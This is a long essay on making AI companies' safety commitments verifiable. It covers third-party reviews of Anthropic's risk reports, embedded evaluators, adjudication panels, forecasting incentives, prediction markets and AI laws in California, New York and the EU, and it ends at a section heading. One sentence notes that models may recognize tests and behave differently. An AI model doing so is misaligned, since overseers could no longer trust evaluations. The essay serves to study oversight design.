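Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires such a review only when two conditions are met. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also believe that the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions.

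The duty therefore starts only when the company itself finds that a model has reached the threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model is below it, Anthropic doesn't have to let anyone check that conclusion, even though it is the one outsiders have the most reason to doubt. However, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any risk report, as Anthropic notes in its list of changes, but that review can be private.

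In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, though it had just concluded that its newest model did not meet it. A literal reader could therefore argue that the next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, might not cover any "highly capable" model. Anthropic would have trouble using that argument to avoid a review, because its plan for meeting the threshold separately promises risk reports that at least one disinterested outsider has reviewed.

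The conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The organization's success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the Trust's approval.

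Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments can therefore arrive up to 37 days after the board gets the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later, but the reviewer would still only be giving advice.

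Anthropic also promises to have outsiders review, roughly once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This resembles an ordinary audit, but the reviewers don't assess whether Anthropic's findings were right.

### What the reviews have found

The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed several of Anthropic's reports before any review was required. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The review came out in May, three months after Anthropic released the model, so it could improve the report but not affect the release.

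The review of the August risk report was more revealing, because the private version was less confident than the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Without an outside reviewer, the public wouldn't have known how close to a factor of 2 Anthropic thought it was.

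METR published its review on November 5, 83 days after the risk report came out. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have had some influence, but Anthropic had begun changing its prospectus before METR published.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how Anthropic trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

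METR was the first to get this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

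METR's first large assessment shows how much it can see in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

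The evaluators now have a stronger right to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that METR's earlier terms allowed Anthropic to veto their entire review, although it didn't remove anything. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto under the new terms. Anthropic can still demand redactions, but METR can disclose that Anthropic demanded them and whether the missing material mattered.

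When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in November, it told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who wants AI progress to slow down.

Amodei's description of the evaluators' role includes no power to halt a training run or a release, so if Anthropic ignored a warning, they could only publish it.

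Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some AI company employees.

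The complaint about authority is correct, and the one about staffing is strong, although METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The evidence on independence is more mixed. Anthropic's conflict rules would not catch ordinary friendships, and a friendly evaluator might give the company the benefit of the doubt without noticing. But METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said they had not. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to publish either statement.

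*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, by METR's Cotra (2026), argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence and to publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether the evaluators were competent. Appointing an adjudicator therefore won't help much unless the commitment's drafters give them a precise question to answer.

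### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

Microsoft and OpenAI went further and agreed that an outside finding would count. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI in return for rights that depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Under their earlier contract, OpenAI's board decided when it had done so. In 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial proxy for AGI, defined as AI capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits.

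In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 regardless.

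The panel's verdict would have decided who got paid, so it would have had far more force than any of METR's reviews. But the announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them, how long they would have to reach a verdict, or how sure they would need to be.

Only OpenAI could start the process. That suited a commercial contract, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft needed protection against a premature claim. But a company bound by a safety commitment would usually prefer never to declare that it has crossed the threshold, so a panel that had to wait for that declaration might never meet.

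The Microsoft-OpenAI panel never had to rule on anything. In April 2026 the companies announced new terms under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft's license to the models and products, now non-exclusive, still runs through 2032. Two companies with ample legal resources and billions of dollars at stake had replaced a disputed trigger with dates. Someone drafting a safety commitment can't always do the same, because nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

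Financial markets have a panel that works better. Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and a standing committee of banks and investment firms decides whether a default has occurred. During Greece's debt crisis, 12 of the committee's 15 members had to agree. If fewer agreed, the question could go to three outside experts. On March 1, 2012, the committee found that Greece had not yet triggered the swaps. Eight days later, after Greece forced reluctant bondholders to accept losses, the committee found unanimously that Greece had triggered them.

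Many of the members' firms traded the swaps, but some gained from a payout and others lost, so no single interest controlled the result. The committee also had its members and voting rules in place before the dispute began. But it had an easier question than an AI panel would, because it was ruling on something that had already happened.

### Regulators and courts

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make much of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Through a defined administrative process, the government could block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their commercial release.

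In the AI Futures Project's reply, Lifland doubted that any process could avoid contested judgments, because he considered the science of risk assessment immature. He supported the testing and the evaluators, but would still rather have the government make those judgments than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Lifland is right that a good process can't settle a scientific disagreement. Two honest officials might follow the same process and reach different answers. But rules such as requiring officials to give notice, publish their reasons and decide by a deadline would make it harder for them to act on a bribe or a grudge.

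American merger law puts disputed forecasts before regulators and courts. It forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", so enforcing it requires a prediction. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. To block the merger, officials generally have to persuade a judge.

In November 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying the media company Time Warner. The government's economist used a model to predict that the merger would cost television customers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. AT&T's experts attacked the model, and after a six-week trial the judge rejected the prediction in June 2018. The process was public and well defined, but the forecast was still contested. The case also took nearly seven months from lawsuit to ruling. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, AI's time horizon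 would grow more than threefold over a period that long.

AT&T did not complete the purchase until it had won in court, so the delay hurt the company but not consumers. But an AI company that could keep training during a court case would have a strong incentive to prolong it.

A court can order a company to hand over documents and issue a binding ruling. But judges aren't experts on AI, and a court can act only if someone has the right to sue. Courts also hear claims for damages after an accident, and Amodei wants to keep that liability alongside regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed, but thought liability would not be enough on its own. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court decides whether they were careful enough only after the harm has happened.

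The five types of adjudicator compare roughly as follows. The ratings are judgments based on the cases above.

| Adjudicator | Access to evidence | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned reviewer | The company's report and whatever else it shares | High | 30 days on paper, often longer | Medium: the company selects the reviewer | Informs |
| Embedded evaluator | Broad, but the company can refuse requests | High, with few staff | Eleven weeks for METR's first large assessment | Medium: the company can end the access | Informs |
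| Contractual panel | Whatever the contract grants | High, if the parties choose well | Days to months, depending on the contract | High, if opposing interests share the appointments | Binds the parties |
| Regulator | Broad, if the law compels disclosure | Medium, unless it hires evaluators | Weeks to months | High from the company, lower from politicians | Binds, subject to appeal |
| Court | Broad, once a case begins | Low on AI, so it relies on expert witnesses | Months to years | High | Binds |

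A company that wants to make a credible commitment before any law requires one could combine embedded evaluators with a contractual panel. The evaluators would already know the evidence when a dispute began, and the panel would have the authority they lack.

### Appointing, paying and removing the panel

The company shouldn't choose the whole panel. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator, and those two choose the third. A company's safety commitment has no obvious other side, so the drafter has to designate one, such as a government safety institute or a group of the company's critics. Both sides should appoint their members before anyone knows which model the panel will judge, because afterwards each side will look for people who have already made up their minds.

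The panel's pay should be the same whatever it finds, and should not depend on the company hiring it again. The company could pay several years' fees in advance to an independent fund. Better still, several companies could pay into the same fund, so that no single company could threaten the panel's income. METR has already assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

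Rules for removing reviewers matter at least as much. Anthropic's policy requires the Trust's approval to select a reviewer but not to remove one. A drafter could give panelists fixed terms, allow removal only for listed reasons, such as leaking secrets or hiding a conflict of interest, and leave the decision to someone outside the company's management. If a seat is empty or the evaluators lose their access, the company should have to act as though the threshold has been reached. Otherwise it could dismiss reviewers to avoid a bad finding.

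### Deadline, proof, appeal and split votes

METR needed eleven weeks for its assessment even with unusually good access, so a panel starting from nothing could not do much in 30 days. With embedded evaluators already in place, 30 days is more realistic. The drafter should also specify what happens if the panel misses the deadline, and ensure that the company cannot benefit from the deadline by handing over documents slowly.

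The drafter also has to set the standard of proof. A panel that shared METR's view of Opus 4.6 would have cleared the model if asked whether the risk was low, but not if asked whether the company had proved that the risk was low. METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly, but probably not, crossed the research threshold. That view would have met a "cannot be ruled out" standard but not a "more likely than not" one.

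The company should be able to appeal on narrow grounds, such as a panelist's undisclosed shares or the panel's failure to consider the company's evidence. If it can reargue the forecast itself, the panel's finding won't settle the dispute. The safeguards should stay in place during the appeal, because otherwise the company will appeal every finding to delay them.

Panels will often split, because commitments are most likely to be disputed when the evidence is close. Suppose a commitment requires four of five panelists to agree, and each one independently has a 60% chance of voting that the model has crossed the threshold. The possible results are:

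| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least four vote that it has crossed | 34% |
| At least four vote that it has not | 9% |
| A 3-2 split either way | 58% |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) In more than half of such cases the panel reaches no finding, and the company has to follow the default. Two friendly panelists are enough to let the company escape the commitment if the default is to carry on, and two determined critics can hold back a safe model if the default is to stop.

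A simple majority of an odd-numbered panel avoids most deadlocks, but one person's vote can decide the outcome. A drafter who wants broader agreement could reverse the default, as snapback does, and keep the safeguards in force unless four panelists vote to lift them. That is easy to justify when the safeguards burden the developer little. For a long halt to development, a split vote could instead lead to a short halt while a second panel, with different members, considers the same evidence.

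## Getting honest forecasts from people with a stake

A panel that rules on a trigger needs forecasts, and the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it. Economists and computer scientists have studied how to pay forecasters so that honesty is in their interest. Their methods work well for questions like tomorrow's weather but badly for a safety trigger, partly because the company can have far more to lose than anyone could pay a forecaster, and partly because a company that stops may prevent the event that would have tested the forecast.

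### Scoring rules and shading

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's payment according to the probability they reported and what then happened. It is proper if a forecaster with no other stake does best by reporting their true probability. The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. If a forecaster reports a probability r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects an average penalty of

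p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when the report matches the belief and grows as the two move apart, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

But because the second term is a square, a small lie costs very little. Suppose a company must stop if the forecast risk is 10% or more, and the forecaster believes it is 12%. Reporting 9% costs the forecaster (0.12 − 0.09)², or 0.0009, of the reward scale, which is the gap between the best and worst possible payments. On a scale of $1 million, that is $900. If staying under 10% saves the company $500 million, the scale would have to be about $556 billion for the penalty to match that saving.

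| True belief | Report | Expected loss as a share of the scale | Scale needed to offset $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | 0.0009 | $556 billion |
| 12% | 9.9% | 0.00044 | $1.1 trillion |
| 20% | 9.9% | 0.0102 | $49 billion |
| 50% | 9.9% | 0.161 | $3.1 billion |

An individual employee has less at stake than the company, but the problem is similar. An employee whose shares would lose $50,000 in a delay would need a scale of about $56 million.

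A drafter could save money by putting the whole incentive at the threshold, because the commitment doesn't depend on whether the risk is 30% or 40%. For example, anyone who reports 10% or more could receive $22.5 billion if the disaster happens and pay $2.5 billion if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the risk is 12% expects to gain $500 million, which just offsets the saving from a low report. The scale is now $25 billion, which is still absurd. For a forecaster who believes the risk is 10.1%, it would have to be $500 billion.

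### Removing the stake

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied how to pay a forecaster who has a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proved that honesty is optimal for the forecaster only if the mayor pays an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from her decision.

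For the AI company, this means paying $500 million whenever its forecast lets it continue. It would then gain nothing by shading its forecast, and even a small scoring payment would give it a reason to be honest. But the charge would be a huge tax on every model that passes, including harmless ones. A government could instead pay the company $500 million to stop, though taxpayers might object.

Either version requires someone to know what stopping would cost the company. If a regulator sets the charge $50 million too low, the company still has $50 million to gain by not stopping. With a Brier scale of $1 billion, it could then profit from shading its forecast by up to 22 percentage points. The company knows its costs best, but it would understate them if it had to pay the charge and exaggerate them if it received the money.

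Boutilier also found that the temptation to misreport is strongest near the threshold, where the decision maker is almost indifferent between stopping and continuing. Suppose stopping's cost to society is also $500 million, and the drafter has correctly derived the 10% threshold from that cost. At a true risk of 12%, stopping would avert an expected loss of $600 million, so a forecast shaded below the threshold would leave society only $100 million worse off. At a true risk of 50%, it would leave society $2 billion worse off. A drafter should therefore worry less about someone who shades 12% to 9% than about someone who reports 9% while believing 50%.

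He advises asking people whose interests match the decision maker's, who have little at stake, or whom the decision maker can require to answer. Keeping the threshold secret also reduces the temptation to misreport, but this isn't possible when the commitment is published.

### When stopping prevents the test

An AI company's decision to stop affects the chance of a disaster, whereas the mayor's decision doesn't affect the rain. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 12% if the company carries on and 1% if it stops. A forecaster asked for a single figure has no accurate answer, because if they report 12%, the company stops and the chance falls to 1%, and if they report 1%, the company carries on and the chance is 12%.

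The Brier score even gives this forecaster a reason to want the company to stop. If the forecaster reports exactly 10%, the company stops and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.018. If the report is just under 10%, the company carries on and the expected penalty is 0.106. The penalty is lower when the company stops only because a year in which little can go wrong is easier to predict.

The forecaster should therefore give two figures, one for each decision. But the company will make only one of those decisions, so the other forecast will never be tested. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to handle this, called a decision market. Traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the organizer cancels the bets on the options not chosen. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this design gives traders a reason to lie.

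Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert falsely reports that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert gets paid for correcting the solar forecast.

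A safety trigger would have the same problem in a more dangerous form, because a trader could profit by holding back evidence that should stop a release. Say the market puts the chance of disaster after a release at 8%, and the last trader, who has no stake in the company, has evidence that it is really 20%. If the trader moves the price to 20%, the company cancels the release, the organizer cancels the bets, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader stops at 9.9%, the release goes ahead, and the trader expects to earn about $4,200 on a $1 million scale for moving the price closer to the truth.

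### Why some schemes act at random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can guarantee honest incentives only if every option always has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The organizer then divides each score by the probability that the chosen option would be picked. If the company releases a model despite an alarming forecast one time in 100, forecasters get 100 times the usual score when it does. On average, they earn what they would have earned if someone had tested both options. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones carry more weight.

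That is fine for exams, but nobody could defend releasing a model with a 12% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster to pay forecasters correctly. Releasing it one time in 100 has an expected cost of $1.2 billion. Cutting the chance of release to one in a million reduces the expected cost to $120,000 but also multiplies the score by a million, so a forecaster on a $1,000 scale could win or lose up to $1 billion. And unless someone else ran the random draw, a company that wanted to release its model could claim that the draw had selected release.

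Researchers have found several ways to avoid acting at random, each with a drawback. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a decision maker who always follows the expert's recommendation can reward the expert for recommending the best option and for correctly stating how well it will turn out on average. The decision maker can't also reward accuracy about anything else, such as the probability of one particular outcome, without tempting the expert to recommend whichever option is easiest to predict. In effect, the expert must own shares in the project and be unable to profit if it goes badly.

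AI company employees often own shares already, but those shares give them a stake in the company's profits rather than the public's welfare, which causes the problem. Still, the result suggests that paying for an honest recommendation to stop is easier than paying for an honest forecast of 12%. A commitment could require both from its panel and make the recommendation decisive.

Another approach is to pay forecasters for predicting a piece of evidence instead of the final outcome. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the decision maker has private evidence about one of the options and scores the forecasters against it. For an AI model, an independent laboratory could test whether novices can complete a dangerous task with the model's help, keep the result sealed, and pay forecasters for predicting it. The laboratory could then score every forecast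 about the test without anyone having to release the model, though the forecasts would be only as useful as the test itself.

The order in which people report also matters. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), a decision maker may not need to randomize if experts report simultaneously, without seeing each other's answers. None of them can be sure which way the decision will go, so each has a reason to be accurate about every option. This works less well if everyone already knows roughly what the others will report, but sealed forecasts take almost no effort to arrange, so a commitment should still use them.

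These schemes are useful for outsiders who have no stake in the answer but might otherwise be careless or follow the crowd. None of them would restrain a forecaster with $500 million at stake.

### Prediction markets as triggers

A drafter could also rely on a public prediction market. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests a 12% chance. Anyone can look up the price, and traders who are wrong lose their own money.

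The company can trade too. In a market that pays traders by the Brier score on a scale of $10 million, pushing the price from 12% to 9% would cost the company $9,000 on average. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but they would try only if they were confident that the company was wrong. Using the average price over several weeks would make manipulation more expensive, but a company that stood to save $500 million could afford to keep pushing for a long time.

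There may also be few other traders. Suppose a two-year contract on an AI disaster costs 10 cents and pays $1 if the disaster happens, and a trader thinks the true chance is 8%. Betting against the disaster costs 90 cents and returns 92 cents on average, a gain of about 2% over two years. Unless the market pays interest, the trader would usually do better with a government bond, so the price can stay too high. Someone who expects an enormous disaster also has little reason to bet on it, because they might not survive to collect.

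Then someone has to decide whether the event happened. In June 2026, more than $345 million in bets on Polymarket depended on whether the United States and Iran had made peace. 杨 explains in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议* that the contract required an agreement stating that the military conflict had ended or would stop permanently, and excluded temporary ceasefires. The two governments had announced an interim deal that would reopen the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days. Some traders thought this obviously did not count. Others pointed out that Pakistan's prime minister had described it as an immediate and permanent end to military operations.

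Polymarket leaves such disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who argue in an online chat room and then vote. They don't have to reveal their names or whether they have bet on the result. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine of them control half the votes. Trading continued during the dispute, so people could bet on how the vote would go. The argument was still going in July, when NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reported that the US-Iran memorandum committed the two countries only to 60 days of talks on a final agreement.

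Polymarket has also had trouble settling a seemingly simpler question. Two investors sued it in July over a market on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of Bitcoin, had sold any in May. Polymarket settled the market as "no", although the investors say Strategy had disclosed the sale of 32 bitcoins in an official filing (Haberler, *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı*, 2026). The suit alleges that Polymarket's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation (Vigna, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, 2026). A contract on whether an AI model "can help" a novice make a "dangerous" weapon would be much easier to dispute than one on a Bitcoin sale.

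Insiders who trade on confidential information are a further difficulty. US authorities have charged a Google security engineer with using confidential data on people's searches to make more than $1 million on Polymarket (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). In September, the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The rival platform Kalshi now requires traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work, and has set up a channel for whistleblowers (商傳媒, *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機*, 2026).

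A drafter might want AI company staff to trade, because they know the test results and would make the price more accurate. But an employee who had bet that a model would stay below a threshold could delay a test to win the bet. Outsiders would also be reluctant to trade against people who had seen the answers, which would leave the market even thinner. A market price is probably best used as one piece of evidence for a panel, or to start a review when it crosses a low threshold. It shouldn't decide whether a company halts development, because the price is too easy to move and the bets are too hard to settle.

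### Ways to game a capability finding

A company doesn't have to corrupt the forecasters if it controls what they see. It can also choose who they are. The main methods and defenses are as follows:

| Method | What the company does | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Weak testing | Gives the model few attempts, poor tools or little time | Publish the method before testing, and have an independent team repeat the test |
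| Choosing the model | Tests a smaller, older or more restricted version | Require tests of the most capable model in internal use, including a version trained not to refuse |
| Delaying the test | Postpones it until after an important release | Set dates in advance, and count the threshold as met if no result appears |
| Redefining the measure | Changes the tasks or the meaning of success after seeing early results | Run the old and new measures on the same model and publish both results |
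| Choosing the forecasters | Picks people whose opinions it already knows | Draw names at random from an agreed list of people without a stake |

Weak testing can greatly understate a model's abilities without anyone falsifying a result. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, and its attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A company that allows one attempt and a company that allows ten would report very different abilities for the same model, and a real attacker could try as often as they liked. Small trials can also mislead. If 20 novices attempt a task with the model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

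Fixing the method in advance prevents the company from choosing the number of attempts after seeing the results. Anthropic objected that its best tests changed too often for this. A commitment can handle that by fixing a minimum set of tests and letting the company add more. The team that repeats the tests should have the same access to the model as the company's staff and be free to use its own methods. The company could also pay that team a bonus for scoring higher than the staff did, which would give the team a reason to look hard for dangerous abilities.

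Models can now often recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so good behavior or a low score in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

Redefining a measure is harder to police because some changes are improvements. Publishing results under both the old and new definitions at least lets outsiders see whether the change moved the model across the threshold. If it did, the panel can apply the stricter result until it has considered the reasons for the change.

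Honest experts can disagree widely, as they did about the risk of an outbreak, so a company that chooses its own forecasters can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. If it knew the candidates' views, it could select five people with low estimates. Drawing names at random prevents this, provided the company doesn't control the list. People on the list shouldn't own shares in AI companies or hope for contracts with them. Some will still have strong opinions about AI, which is another reason to draw several names.

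Short-range questions can show which forecasters are accurate. Each quarter, panelists might predict the score an independent evaluator will measure or how many novices will complete a task. These questions should have numerical answers or probabilities near 50%, because forecasts of rare events provide little evidence of accuracy. For example, if someone consistently reports 9% when the true chance is 12%, it would take about 600 such forecasts to reach 20 to 1 odds that they were shading their numbers. A forecaster could also answer all the short-range questions honestly and lie only on the forecast that triggers the commitment.

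A short-range question makes a better trigger, where one is available. The panel could forecast the result of a trial that will finish in 60 days whatever anyone predicts, and the company would follow the forecast until the result replaced it. If stopping costs $500 million a year, a forecast biased in the company's favor would then save it only about $82 million, and everyone would soon see how far off the forecast was. The drafter would have to agree beforehand on what each possible result means for the company's obligations.

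Publishing every forecast, with its date and reasons, makes it harder for forecasters to change their story later. Other experts can check whether the reasons support the number, and whether a forecaster's estimates tend to fall when they approach a threshold. Some details about weapons would have to stay confidential, but the numbers could usually be published.

Even a complete public record can't show that someone reported 9% while believing 12%. The best evidence of that would be a private message or testimony from a colleague who heard them admit it. Employees are also most likely to know that the company has a stronger model it didn't test, or that it ran a test twice and published only the lower score. A company's commitment should let employees take such evidence straight to the adjudicator, state that confidentiality agreements don't apply when they do, and forbid the company from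 punishing them for it.

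## Attaching a penalty and limiting the right to amend

Even if a panel finds that a company has crossed its threshold, the company can ignore the finding or rewrite the commitment unless it faces a penalty for doing so. A safety policy on a company's website usually isn't a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. Governments can still hold the company to account for breaking its published rules, for misleading people about its safety, or for creating a danger, even one it never promised to prevent.

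### California and New York: breaking a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. If the company breaks its framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

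SB 53 makes a voluntary threshold legally binding, but the company still sets the threshold. The founder of the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, called this a low floor. He told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a company only has to choose a plan, be honest about it and change it as needed.

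The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company has followed its framework. It exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", which protects most disputed forecasts. If outside experts' estimates of a risk range from 5% to 40%, a company that publishes 9% has made a reasonable statement. The Attorney General would have to show that the company didn't believe that figure, and would probably need an employee's help.

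SB 53 protects those employees who work on assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't list private panels among the recipients, so a company that sets one up should promise the same protection to employees who report to it.

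SB 53 has two gaps in coverage that matter for forecast triggers. The framework only has to apply to models above 10²⁶ operations, which leaves out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definition by January 2027. The law also enforces only the framework, so it probably doesn't cover promises a company makes elsewhere, such as OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause or the waiting period Amodei announced in an essay.

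The penalty is small too. If a company saved $500 million by ignoring a threshold, the Attorney General would have to prove 500 violations to cancel the gain, and the law does not explain how to count them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The final version closely tracks California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's law has no such ban. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million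 for later ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York added a regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can write rules and will enforce parts of the act alongside the Attorney General. If those rules can specify what a framework must contain, New York could require more precise thresholds than California does.

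### The European Union: risk tiers and a compulsory forecast

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with the danger more directly by requiring companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in that group. A company can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show in another way that it complies.

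Under the code, a company normally defines tiers of model capability for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company describes the safeguards that each tier would require. It can continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

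The code also requires the company to forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

A company that predicts it will reach the next tier in late 2028 but reaches it in early 2027 hasn't broken the code just by being wrong. But the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and can see whether the company's predicted dates are always too late. A drafter could turn the estimate into a trigger by requiring the next tier's safeguards to be ready six months before the earliest date in the company's estimated range. The company would then have a reason to predict later dates, so the AI Office would need someone else's forecast to compare with the company's.

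Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €17 billion, the maximum fine is about €510 million, which is large enough to matter. The fine is for infringing the act, not for breaking the code itself, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

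The act also gives the Commission a more direct way to make a promise binding. If it has serious concerns about a model, it can open talks with the company, and if the company offers to take specified measures, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A threshold negotiated this way would be much harder to abandon than one the company has only published on its website.

Europe's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might struggle to enforce a promise to stop training an unreleased model. Signatories of the code do, however, agree to assess risks during development.

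### California's suit against OpenAI

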